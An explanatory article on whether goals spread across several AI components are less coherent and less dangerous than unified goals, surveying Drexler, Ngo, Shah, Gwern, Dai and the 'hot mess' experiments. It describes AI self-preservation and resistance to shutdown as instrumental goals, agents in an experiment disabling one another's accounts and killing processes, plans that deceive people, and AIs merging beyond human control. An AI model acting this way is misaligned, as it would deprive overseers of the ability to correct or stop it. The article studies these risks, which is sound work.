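# Whether goals distributed across AI components are less coherent and less dangerous than unified goals

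## What it means for a goal to be distributed across AI components

In AI safety, a goal is distributed when a system of several AI models and tools behaves as if it pursued that goal, although no single part holds it. The opposite is a unified goal, a single goal that governs the whole system's choices. Researchers disagree about whether distributed goals are safer.

The dispute goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had mostly pictured a single mind-like agent with its own plans. Drexler instead described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, including creating new services. Rohin Shah, summarizing the report, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded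 resources in bounded time. The usual example is translation. Drexler argued that such services could together do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do, without anyone needing to build the agent.

In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai soon objected, asking why nobody would combine the services into an agent as soon as they could. Shah expected a single agent, once feasible, to outperform the collection of services at most tasks. Drexler had already treated the unintended emergence of problematic agent behavior as a real concern in his report.

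In 2019 this was an argument about the future, but by 2026 teams of AI agents (models that take actions, such as running commands or placing orders) are in ordinary use, at least among programmers. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a lead agent oversees several others that divide a goal among themselves, pick tasks from a common list and message one another. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code supported such teams by February. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

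Elsewhere, deliberately designed teams of agents are less common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a mid-year snapshot, reports that organisations own many agents but seldom connect them on purpose. Agents still interact without being designed as a team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points to products in which several people's agents fill one group food order or work in one company chat channel, each acting for its own user.

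### Components, composites and orchestrators

The definitions use an invented example, an online shop for household goods that runs on three AI programs from three vendors. All the shop's numbers are made up.

A demand forecaster predicts next week's sales of each product and is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. A price setter chooses the prices and is scored on profit from the forecast sales. An advertisement buyer decides which products to promote and is scored on revenue per advertising dollar, counting everything a new customer buys over the following year.

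Each program is a *component*, meaning one model, agent or tool that does part of the work of a larger AI system. The three together form a *composite*, an AI system made of several interacting components, considered as a whole. The owner bought the three tools and connected them, and nobody had to design the composite. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that systems can emerge from the interactions of their components and, over time, come to operate in a way that pursues goals.

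Many composites also contain an *orchestrator*, a component that divides the work, assigns it to other components and combines the results. Suppose the owner adds a language model as the orchestrator and instructs it to make the shop profitable over the year. The orchestrator now has a goal for the whole shop, but the shop may still lack a unified goal. If the orchestrator can only forward requests, and the price setter keeps maximizing profit on next week's forecast, the orchestrator's goal has little effect on what the shop does.

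Dividing work among components does not always divide the goal. Martin describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, in which the lead was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts. The team still had a single written aim, which was to prove an explicit list of 60 statements, including the final theorem.

### Represented goals and system-level goals

The shop's printer sales collapse whenever the price goes up, because shoppers compare prices, so the price setter keeps printers cheap. Ink sales hardly change when the price rises, because printer owners need the cartridges, so the price setter gradually raises the price of ink. Printer advertisements do very well on the advertisement buyer's metric, because each new printer owner spends a year buying ink. After some months, the shop is promoting cheap printers and selling expensive ink to the people who bought them, which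 an outsider would call a plan to lock customers in.

No component contains such a plan. A *represented goal* is one that a component encodes and uses to choose its actions. The price setter's only represented goal is profit on next week's forecast. A *system-level goal* is one that an observer is justified in ascribing to a composite because it predicts the composite's behavior, whether or not any component represents it. Locking customers in is a system-level goal, so if the shop starts to stock coffee machines, the outsider will expect cheap machines and expensive pods, and will be right without knowing anything about the three metrics.

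Work on single neural networks draws a similar distinction. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behavior alone does not establish this, because the definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. The paper uses the term "behavioral objective" for the objective a system appears to pursue. Formally, this is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a system's choices.

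The bottle cap also shows how a behavioral objective can be trivial. As Hubinger and colleagues note, anything has one if "do exactly what this object does" counts. A system-level goal must therefore be much simpler than a record of the system's behavior, and it must help an observer predict cases they have not yet seen. By this standard, "lock customers in" counts as a goal but "behave like this shop" does not.

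*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a group's objectives as supervening on those of its members, which means that the group's objectives cannot change unless the members' objectives change. In the shop, if the advertisement buyer's metric counted only a customer's first purchase, printers would lose much of their promotion and the lock-in would weaken. Strictly, the claim holds only while the surroundings stay fixed, because the same three metrics might produce no lock-in in a shop without ink or coffee pods. Some philosophers go further and count certain groups as agents in their own right, but a system-level goal, as the term is used here, does not require that.

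### Coherence, persistence and self-protection

The components do less well with kettles. The advertisement buyer promotes a $30 kettle, visits jump and the forecast rises. The price setter responds by raising the price to $38. Bargain hunters leave, the advertisements stop being profitable, and the advertisement buyer withdraws them. The forecast falls, the price returns to $30, and the cycle repeats. If each round costs $400 in advertising and brings in $300 of extra profit, the shop loses $100 each time, even though every component follows its own metric.

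*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals across situations and over time. It can vary by topic, as in this shop, which is fairly coherent about ink but quite incoherent about kettles.

*Persistence* is continued pursuit of a goal over time, through interruptions and the replacement of parts. The ink strategy persists because ink stays expensive even if the owner replaces the price setter with another vendor's product that has the same metric. Neither persistence nor coherence guarantees the other. A price setter used only for a one-day sale can rank every price by one consistent rule, but it doesn't persist. The three components can each pursue their own metric for years while undoing one another's work on kettles, so together they persist without being coherent.

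*Self-protection* is behavior that keeps a system from being shut down, altered or deprived of resources. The ink strategy is coherent and persistent, but it doesn't protect itself. The owner can end it by fixing the price of ink by hand, and nothing in the shop will resist. This changes if the owner installs a watchdog, an ordinary script that restarts any program that stops. Because the script doesn't distinguish crashes from deliberate shutdowns, it restarts the price setter even after the owner switches it off. The shop now protects itself, although a goal of survival isn't represented anywhere in it. The script also preserves everything else the shop does, including the wasteful kettle routine.

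Real agents have shown some of these properties without the others. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to convert the same server software, each to a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. Each agent persisted and protected its own work, but the three together had no consistent aim for the software. With the model Mythos 5, however, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

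### Utility functions

Decision theory supplies the standard way to make coherence exact. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Where results are uncertain, the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose the shop's owner assigns a utility of 0 to a ruinous year, 0.7 to a modest year and 1 to an excellent year. A plan that guarantees a modest year has an expected utility of 0.7. A gamble with even odds of a ruinous or an excellent year has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the owner takes the safe plan.

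An agent does not need to store such numbers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices among gambles meet four conditions, those choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options, even if it ranks them equal. Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks A above B, and B above C, also ranks A above C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, which rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into both A and B, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

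The kettle routine violates transitivity if one treats the shop as a single chooser. Starting at $30 without advertisements, the shop adds advertisements, raises the price to $38, drops the advertisements, and then lowers the price back to $30. Read as preferences, these four moves form a cycle, so no numbers assigned to the four combinations of price and advertising can rise at every step. Yet each component may satisfy all four conditions by itself. Shah makes the general point that a system of agents that are rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense need not look rational in that sense as a whole.

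The conditions are less demanding than they sound. Drexler observes that an agent meets them if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and so has no chance to contradict itself. Even the kettle routine could meet them, given a utility function over entire histories that ranks the exact sequence of prices and advertisements that occurred highest, which is the same problem as with the bottle cap. The formal test can rule out such cases only if somebody limits in advance what the utility function may refer to, for instance to the shop's profits. The coherence that matters for safety therefore requires more than some utility function. It requires goals that are simple enough to use for predicting behavior and that stay the same from one situation to the next.

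### Why researchers have feared unified goals

The classic argument concerns *instrumental goals*, which an agent adopts because they help with something else. The shop's orchestrator could have one aim, the highest total profit over ten years, along with real planning ability and full control of the other components. The shop must stay open to keep earning, so plans that make it hard for the owner to close it score better than plans in which it closes next spring. Plans that accumulate money and computing power also score better, because both help with almost any route to profit. So do plans that stop the owner from rewriting the aim, because an orchestrator less focused on profit would earn less. None of this was in the instruction, and the reasoning hardly changes if the aim is to prove theorems or plant trees instead.

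The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument well known. Drexler reproduces Bostrom's list of the subgoals that a wide range of final goals would favor: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Drexler stresses that the argument applies only to final goals that concern the future. A translation program, however intelligent it is, has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. So the argument covers almost any long-range goal, in an agent that can plan and foresee its own shutdown.

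A unified goal makes the system more dangerous because every component can use what one component gains. Money from the price setter can pay for the orchestrator's plan, and if the owner's supervision of one component has a gap, the others can use it too.

But the argument requires a planner, a component that encodes the goal, foresees the shutdown and selects a plan that averts it. The ink strategy has no such component. If the owner stops selling ink, the price setter just sets prices for the remaining products. A system-level goal may therefore not produce the instrumental goals that a represented goal with the same content would. Much of the case for the safety of distributed goals depends on this difference, but relying on it too heavily is risky, because the watchdog script resisted the owner without planning anything.

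### Two separate questions

Whether distributed goals are less coherent than unified ones depends on how composites behave, not on the definitions, since the shop's ink strategy is both distributed and coherent. The answer may change as developers change how they train and connect the components, and an owner who notices the $100 losses on kettles has an obvious reason to make such changes.

Whether a less coherent system is less dangerous depends on the kind of harm. An incoherent composite may be unable to carry out a long plan against its owner, but it may still quickly wreck a server. Comparing its safety with a unified agent's is also difficult, because incoherence can make a system less useful as well as less threatening. If a composite is safer than a more capable unified agent, this may be only because it is less capable, and its safety advantage would then shrink as it improved.

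Skeptics of the classic argument hold that distributed goals are both less coherent and less dangerous than unified ones. Critics who expect composite systems to become integrated accept, at most, that distributed goals are less coherent for now. Others can fully accept that distributed goals are less coherent and still deny that this makes anyone safe, because they think serious harm doesn't require a coherent goal.

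## The case that distributed goals are less coherent and safer

Skeptics of the classic argument rely on section 6 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which Drexler denies that a system of rational AI agents has to behave like one larger agent. They also rely on more recent experiments, in which single AI models' errors on long tasks look more like random variation than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If both arguments hold, the components' goals don't have to merge, and the components themselves are poor at pursuing any goal for long.

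### Drexler's argument

Drexler disputes the assumption, common in informal discussions of AI safety, that one can, or even must, model a system of rational agents as a single agent. If that were true, the dangers described in the classic argument would apply to any large collection of AI services, however modest each service was.

Drexler grants that each service is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because their conditions are easy to meet. Even a superhuman translation program meets them, since it is a fixed function from one text to another. However much knowledge it draws on, it makes no series of choices in which it could contradict itself. A system that drives a car does make such choices, and it might consult superhuman predictions of which maneuvers people would disapprove of, but its only goal is to reach the destination its passenger picked.

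The next premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can accompany almost any final goal. The thesis allows a highly intelligent machine to have a goal limited in scope and duration, as well as the terrible goals that writers on AI risk usually cite it to warn about. In Drexler's view, a limited goal would not produce the usual instrumental goals. An AI service with such a goal also does not need to make itself more capable, because improving services is a task for other services.

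There is also no single correct way to add the components' goals together. Suppose the shop has one free slot on its front page. The price setter assigns a utility of 1 to showing printers there and 0 to showing kettles. The advertisement buyer assigns 0 to printers and 0.6 to kettles. Printers have the higher total, 1 to 0.6. But doubling all the advertisement buyer's utilities changes none of its choices, and it gives kettles the higher total, 1.2 to 1. Nothing about the two components settles which total is right, so the shop has no utility function of its own until somebody chooses how to scale one component's utilities against the other's. This is what Drexler means when he says there is no canonical way to aggregate utilities over agents.

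Rational agents can also leave one another worse off than necessary. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose the price setter and the advertisement buyer can both email the shop's customers. If both write weekly, each gets 3 points. If only one switches to daily emails, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both write daily, customers start ignoring the shop and each gets 2. Each component scores higher by writing daily whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so two rational components both write daily. They get 2 points each when they could have had 3 each, so the outcome is not Pareto optimal, and a single agent that valued both scores would not choose it.

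Drexler thinks conflict between AI services can be useful. One service can propose actions while a rival criticizes them, and the client benefits from the disagreement, at least as long as the services do not collude. He believes designers can prevent collusion.

The last objection is that treating several agents as one assumes a limit on communication that does not exist. A person who deals with several agents can choose which one to talk to, whereas every question to a unified agent goes to the same planner. The shop's owner, for example, can take the forecaster's numbers to a competing forecaster and ask what is wrong with them.

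Shah regards such odd group behavior as the whole subject of game theory. Shah also argues that services should be safer because they interact through defined channels, so an overseer can check which other services each one calls on, even if its inner workings are opaque. Training for a narrow task also tends to remove planning that does not help with that task. In a 2018 talk, Drexler added that even in military planning, where many of the services would be agents, commanders would ask for a choice of options because they would not want to give up their power to a system that guesses what they want.

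### "Need not" and "will not"

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a system of rational agents *need not* maximize a utility function, not that it *will not* or even that it usually won't. The email conflict disappears if the owner scores both components on their joint result. The lack of a canonical exchange rate doesn't prevent this, since the owner can pick one and train the components on the total.

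Drexler concedes much of this. He accepts that services can be fully general, so somebody could combine them into a unitary agent. He also accepts that powerful agents could emerge from AI services unintentionally, as they did from simpler cognitive systems in evolution. His main reply is that researchers would have warning, because perverse interactions between services would be routine and researchers would have long experience with them. He says the crucial question is how much of the space of possible AI systems tends to develop into mind-like agents, and argues that it is far from all of it. That is plausible, but section 6 gives no way to estimate the share.

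Bounded tasks are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. Shah doubted that narrow training is a sufficient safeguard for an agent that keeps learning in use, or that has an external memory in which it can carry out plans its training never shaped. In the discussion, Wei Dai described someone who strips out whatever made a planning service's plans suitable for human readers, then asks it for a plan to cure cancer. The service stops once it has delivered the plan, but the plan might include deceiving people who would interfere. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan, and thought this easier to fix, but offered only tentative reasons. Language models make bounded tasks even harder to separate from long-range goals, because the same model can translate a sentence and, given another prompt, act out a character with long-range plans.

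### The hot mess theory

Drexler's argument allows for incoherence but does not predict it. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that agents tend to become *less* coherent as they become more intelligent. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and it should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. Humans, apparently the smartest animals, sabotage their own plans and keep changing their objectives.

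If the theory is right, misalignment should at least be easier to notice in an incoherent AI, because it will misbehave visibly at every stage of its development. A coherent AI with a subtly wrong goal may cooperate until that goal conflicts with human interests.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 volunteers who had research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five volunteers then ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. No one did both rankings or knew the hypothesis. On average, the organizations judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, and the same was true of living creatures and AI models.

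The result on organizations is the most relevant to composites, because an organization also divides its work among many agents, but it is weak evidence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence and disagreed wildly about coherence, which made Sohl-Dickstein doubt what exactly the question had measured. A commenter on his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, pointed out a selection effect. Organizations become notable by being intelligent or coherent, so those that are neither don't get listed. Among the listed organizations, the two qualities will seem to trade off even if they are unrelated in organizations generally.

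Sohl-Dickstein also raised the possibility that a company's internal rules direct many people toward a more coherent goal than any of them would achieve alone. If so, a well-run composite could be more coherent than its components, which would count against the skeptics' view.

Even if coherence does decline, a system may not become less effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. By this measure, a system with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, compared with 8 for a system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% coherently.

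### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right price for a kettle is $30, and a model that sets prices is run four times and answers $32, $36, $32 and $36. The average is $34, so the bias is 4 and its square is 16. Each answer is $2 from the average, so the variance is 4. The error is 16 + 4 = 20, which is also the average squared distance of the answers from $30.

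*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, which here is 4/20 = 0.2. A price setter that always answered $34 would score 0, while one that alternated between $26 and $34 would score 1 because its average would be right. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal should miss in the same direction every time and so score close to 0.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software that had to pass automatic tests, and answered safety questions on topics such as their own survival. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at nearly every question and repair.

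Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence at nearly the same accuracy. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

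The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not. The clearest rise came from an artificial task in which the team trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved at aiming for the right point sooner than they improved at moving toward it consistently.

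In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of length their most robust finding and the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent". They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model is not naturally an optimizer. It works step by step, small deviations add up unless something corrects them, and very few possible systems of this kind steadily optimize anything. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet developers build ones that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, but replied that developers have to work for every such property. In his view, they are working to lower the overall error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into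 bias and variance. This is a fair reply about the composition of errors, but it gives no reason to expect that AI systems will remain bad at long tasks.

### What the ratio leaves out

Error-incoherence can rise even as a system becomes more accurate and its answers less scattered. Suppose an upgrade to the price setter cuts its squared bias from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3. Total error falls from 20 to 4, but error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.75. RobertM asks why anyone should find it reassuring that a model with almost no error has high error-incoherence.

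Sohl-Dickstein answers that the ratio concerns the kind of error a model makes, and that a high ratio is still reassuring. If a model with a high ratio pursues a wrong goal, that goal will differ between copies and change from moment to moment. This is an advantage for composites, because copies with different wrong goals would have difficulty cooperating on anything harmful.

There is also a technical flaw. On a multiple-choice question, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show, the score is approximately

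(1 − share of attempts giving the model's most common answer) / (1 − share giving the right answer)

If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the score is about 1, however rarely the model makes mistakes. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented results for a question with three options. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125, and one that spread its answers evenly over all three options scored 0.940. By this measure, the reliable model was more incoherent than the one whose answers were no better than random guessing.

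The flaw affects comparisons between models of different sizes. A weak model answers many questions with the same wrong answer every time, which keeps its ratio low. As models improve, such questions become rarer and the ratio rises, even if the models change their answers less often. Graham and colleagues re-analyzed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families. These results substantially weaken the claim that larger language models are less coherent.

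The finding about length holds up better. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, so the flaw should have lowered their scores on those questions, not raised them. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different objection, that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The effect would then come from the questions and be little evidence about the models. The comparison of shorter and longer attempts does not rule this out.

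Every score also compares separate attempts, so a model that pursued one goal steadily within each run, but a different goal in every run, would look incoherent even though each run might be dangerous. One of the paper's researchers conceded, in reply to RobertM, that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that the ratio also combines failures with different causes and remedies.

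The method also requires a known right answer, so it cannot readily detect hidden or open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks specified the intended goal properly, but they worry about cases where training does not. If the training objective is wrong, a more capable model will follow it more faithfully, and the resulting error will be almost all bias. The shop's ink strategy is this kind of error, since each component follows its metric well and customers end up locked in every time.

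### Evidence from later models

No one appears to have repeated the full experiment on the models of late 2026, but several studies test parts of it. Graham and colleagues put 175 questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, asking each question 20 times. They chose questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious answer, so that a coherent model would have little reason to change its answer. Another model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 models averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 would mean no contradictions.

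This is strong evidence against the view that current models are incoherent in what they say about values, advice and themselves, but weak evidence about long tasks, because the models had no tools and answered one question at a time.

The same study gives the skeptics some unexpected support, because further training on narrow material made GPT-4.1 much less consistent. A version trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question. Two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers also became less consistent, until the researchers mixed in ordinary data. Drexler's services are specialists, so narrow training might make them less coherent outside their specialty. But it would hardly make them safer, since the insecure-code version sometimes claimed to want power and sometimes described its bad behavior as well-intentioned.

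Errors can also be consistent without coming from a goal. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on following tangled paths in images and reporting a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, which is too often to be chance given the number of possible sequences. Variance does not dominate these errors, but giving the same wrong answer twice doesn't mean a model is pursuing a goal. The balance of bias and variance in a model's errors is therefore a poor measure of whether it has misaligned goals.

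Long simulated jobs fit the skeptics' account better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens of text. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The collapses did not clearly coincide with the model running out of memory for earlier text. An agent with this weakness would struggle to carry out a long plan against its owner, just as it would struggle to run the business.

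Better measures could separate unreliability from lack of skill. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent's variation between runs with the largest variation possible at its level of accuracy. The resulting consistency score avoids the problem with error-incoherence, which can change merely because an agent becomes more accurate.

### From single models to composites

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single models, but the skeptics' conclusion is about composites. Connecting models can reduce inconsistency as well as increase it. Hägele and colleagues demonstrated a reduction themselves with an *ensemble*, which averages the answers from several attempts into one. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

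The shop could do this with its price setter by having an orchestrator run four independent copies and average their prices. The variance would drop from 4 to 1, while the squared bias would stay at 16. The error would then be 17, and error-incoherence would fall from 0.2 to about 0.06. The composite would be more coherent than its components, and almost all the remaining error would be the consistent kind that is the concern in the classic argument.

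Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical when an agent acts in the world and cannot return to the starting point. For example, an orchestrator can't average four emails that have already gone out, as it could four suggested prices. Averaging also doesn't help when components have different goals, such as the price setter and the advertisement buyer in their conflict over kettles. However, Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce incoherence too, and having an orchestrator check its helpers' work before acting on it would be one of them.

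## The case that integration will make the system's goals coherent

The shop's owner could stop the $100 losses on kettles by scoring all the components by the same measure. Critics of Drexler's position expect most owners to do this, since a composite whose parts undo one another's work earns less than one whose parts cooperate. *Integration pressure* is any force, such as joint training or the effort of coordination, that favors making components work as one agent. The critics think this pressure is strong enough to make a composite's goals coherent even if they start out incoherent.

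### Ngo's trade-off

In 2019 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed AI services with Drexler several times, summed up the main objection as a trade-off: more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The second half of the trade-off matters most if tasks don't divide cleanly. Ngo's example was writing the objection itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo had formed that impression through conversations and reading, connected it to a good deal of background knowledge, and kept revising it while writing. It's hard to see how one service could hold that impression while a separate service used it to write the essay.

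Ngo objected only to modular systems in which people must specify, or at least understand, each module's job and connections. Drexler's safety argument requires modules of this kind. Without that requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. Even in 2019, systems trained end to end, whose internal division of work was settled by training, were outperforming systems with hand-designed parts.

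People also reuse most of their mental abilities from one task to the next. If the price setter, the advertisement buyer and a customer-service program all need to understand shoppers, building that understanding once takes less work than building it three times. A single system that learned new tasks as quickly as a person does would also save retraining. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

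Finally, Ngo expected firms to take people out of the loop. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the executive only adds delay. The firm then has a reason to connect the adviser directly to the systems that act, and it might give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

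### Whether tasks can be divided

Shah replied that broad knowledge doesn't make a system an agent, since even a good translator needs it. He also argued that keeping a human in the loop doesn't have to slow things down much. A driver can follow a navigation app almost all the time and still refuse to turn onto a closed road, and an executive could treat an AI adviser the same way. Ngo answered that such an executive would only be deciding whether to stop the AI. The AI would be doing the chief executive's job, and the human would have become the board of directors. Shah thought that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with how little they fear they would have over a superintelligence.

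They also disagreed about which precedent to reason from, and neither persuaded the other. Ngo started from evolution, which has produced only one generally intelligent species, humans, who are agents with open-ended goals. Shah instead started from the history of technology, in which people have mostly built devices for particular jobs.

Ngo suspected that the system that hands out the work would need to plan over arbitrarily long periods to coordinate arbitrary tasks, which could make that system itself dangerous. Shah expected developers to build it out of bounded services too. Ngo then suggested that their disagreement was probably about how decomposable such tasks are, and Shah agreed that this was the crux.

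The rest of the argument depends on whether every valuable task, including planning and coordination, breaks into bounded parts that need little shared context. If they all do, no component ever needs a long-range goal for the whole. If some don't, some component has to handle the entire problem, and a developer who refuses to build that component leaves those tasks to competitors. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report gives the hard case of planning a defense against nuclear attack, which has few past examples to train on and seems to require common sense from many fields. Drexler accepts that such work may need a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to learn on the job, but denies that it needs an agent.

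Evidence from the systems of 2026 supports each side in part. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organization of up to nine agents. The organization improved most over a single agent on knowledge work that agents can divide, and it did no better on coding benchmarks. When the single agent could write as much text as the whole organization, it achieved about four fifths of the organization's gain. The organization's clearest advantage was speed, with similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

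So a good deal of work does divide, as Shah expected. But all nine agents run on the same general model and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far, so they are not Drexler's narrow specialists. Ngo's argument about reusing faculties has held up better than the argument that tasks won't split.

### Why tools become agents

Drexler's services resemble an older proposal, "tool AI", which would give people information and leave all action to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose out to agents because people are slow and because acting makes a system more intelligent.

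The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose the shop takes ten minutes to change a price, five for the price setter's calculation and five for the owner's approval. However fast the price setter becomes, each change will still take at least five minutes, so the shop can at most double its pace. At the start, dropping the approval would also only double the pace. But once the calculation takes five seconds, dropping the approval makes the shop 61 times as fast. The owner's involvement therefore slows the shop by a larger factor as the AI gets faster.

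The human check may also become less useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The argument about intelligence is that systems learn better when they can act. If the shop has never charged $34 for a kettle, a forecaster that only receives past sales has to guess what would happen at that price, while one that can set the price for a day can find out. It can test the prices it is most uncertain about and stop when it knows enough. Gwern extends this to choices inside the system, such as which data to train on and how long to compute. Gwern also argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose only to answer, as a tool does. This holds only if the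 agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Both arguments explain why components would become agents, but not why several of them would become one agent. More freedom to act could even make a composite less coherent. If the price setter tests a new price on the day the advertisement buyer tests a new slogan, neither can tell what changed the sales. An orchestrator that controls both can schedule the tests on different days and learn from each. Gwern makes the more general claim that an algorithm can do more when it can model and control more of its surroundings, which for an orchestrator include the other components.

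### Merging goals

Wei Dai, who had objected to Drexler's proposal, describes a more direct way for separate AIs to become unified. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares the choice facing two AIs that want to cooperate to the choice facing two companies. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side hides information. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but creates a large firm whose employees have aims of their own.

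AIs might be able to merge without the second problem. They would first agree on how much weight to give each one's utility function. They would then build a third AI to maximize the weighted average, with each checking during construction that the new AI will do so. Finally, they would transfer all their information and property to it. They would only have to do this checking once, whereas a company has to keep supervising its employees.

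Both sides of the email conflict from the skeptics' case could gain from a merger. As separate systems, the price setter and the advertisement buyer both email customers daily and get 2 points each. A merged system that weighted them equally would send both sets of emails weekly, because the average is 3 points if both write weekly, 2.5 if only one does, and 2 if both write daily. Each side would then get 3 points. But if the price setter's weight were above two thirds, the merged system would do best by sending the price setter's emails daily and the advertisement buyer's weekly. The advertisement buyer would then get 1 point, less than it had before, so it would do better to refuse the merger. Any weights that leave both sides better off would work, even though none of them is canonical.

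In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai also argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that people could live safely beside far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws. Dai added that an AI that lets people shut it down seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, so if merging is a competitive advantage, controllable AIs will lack it.

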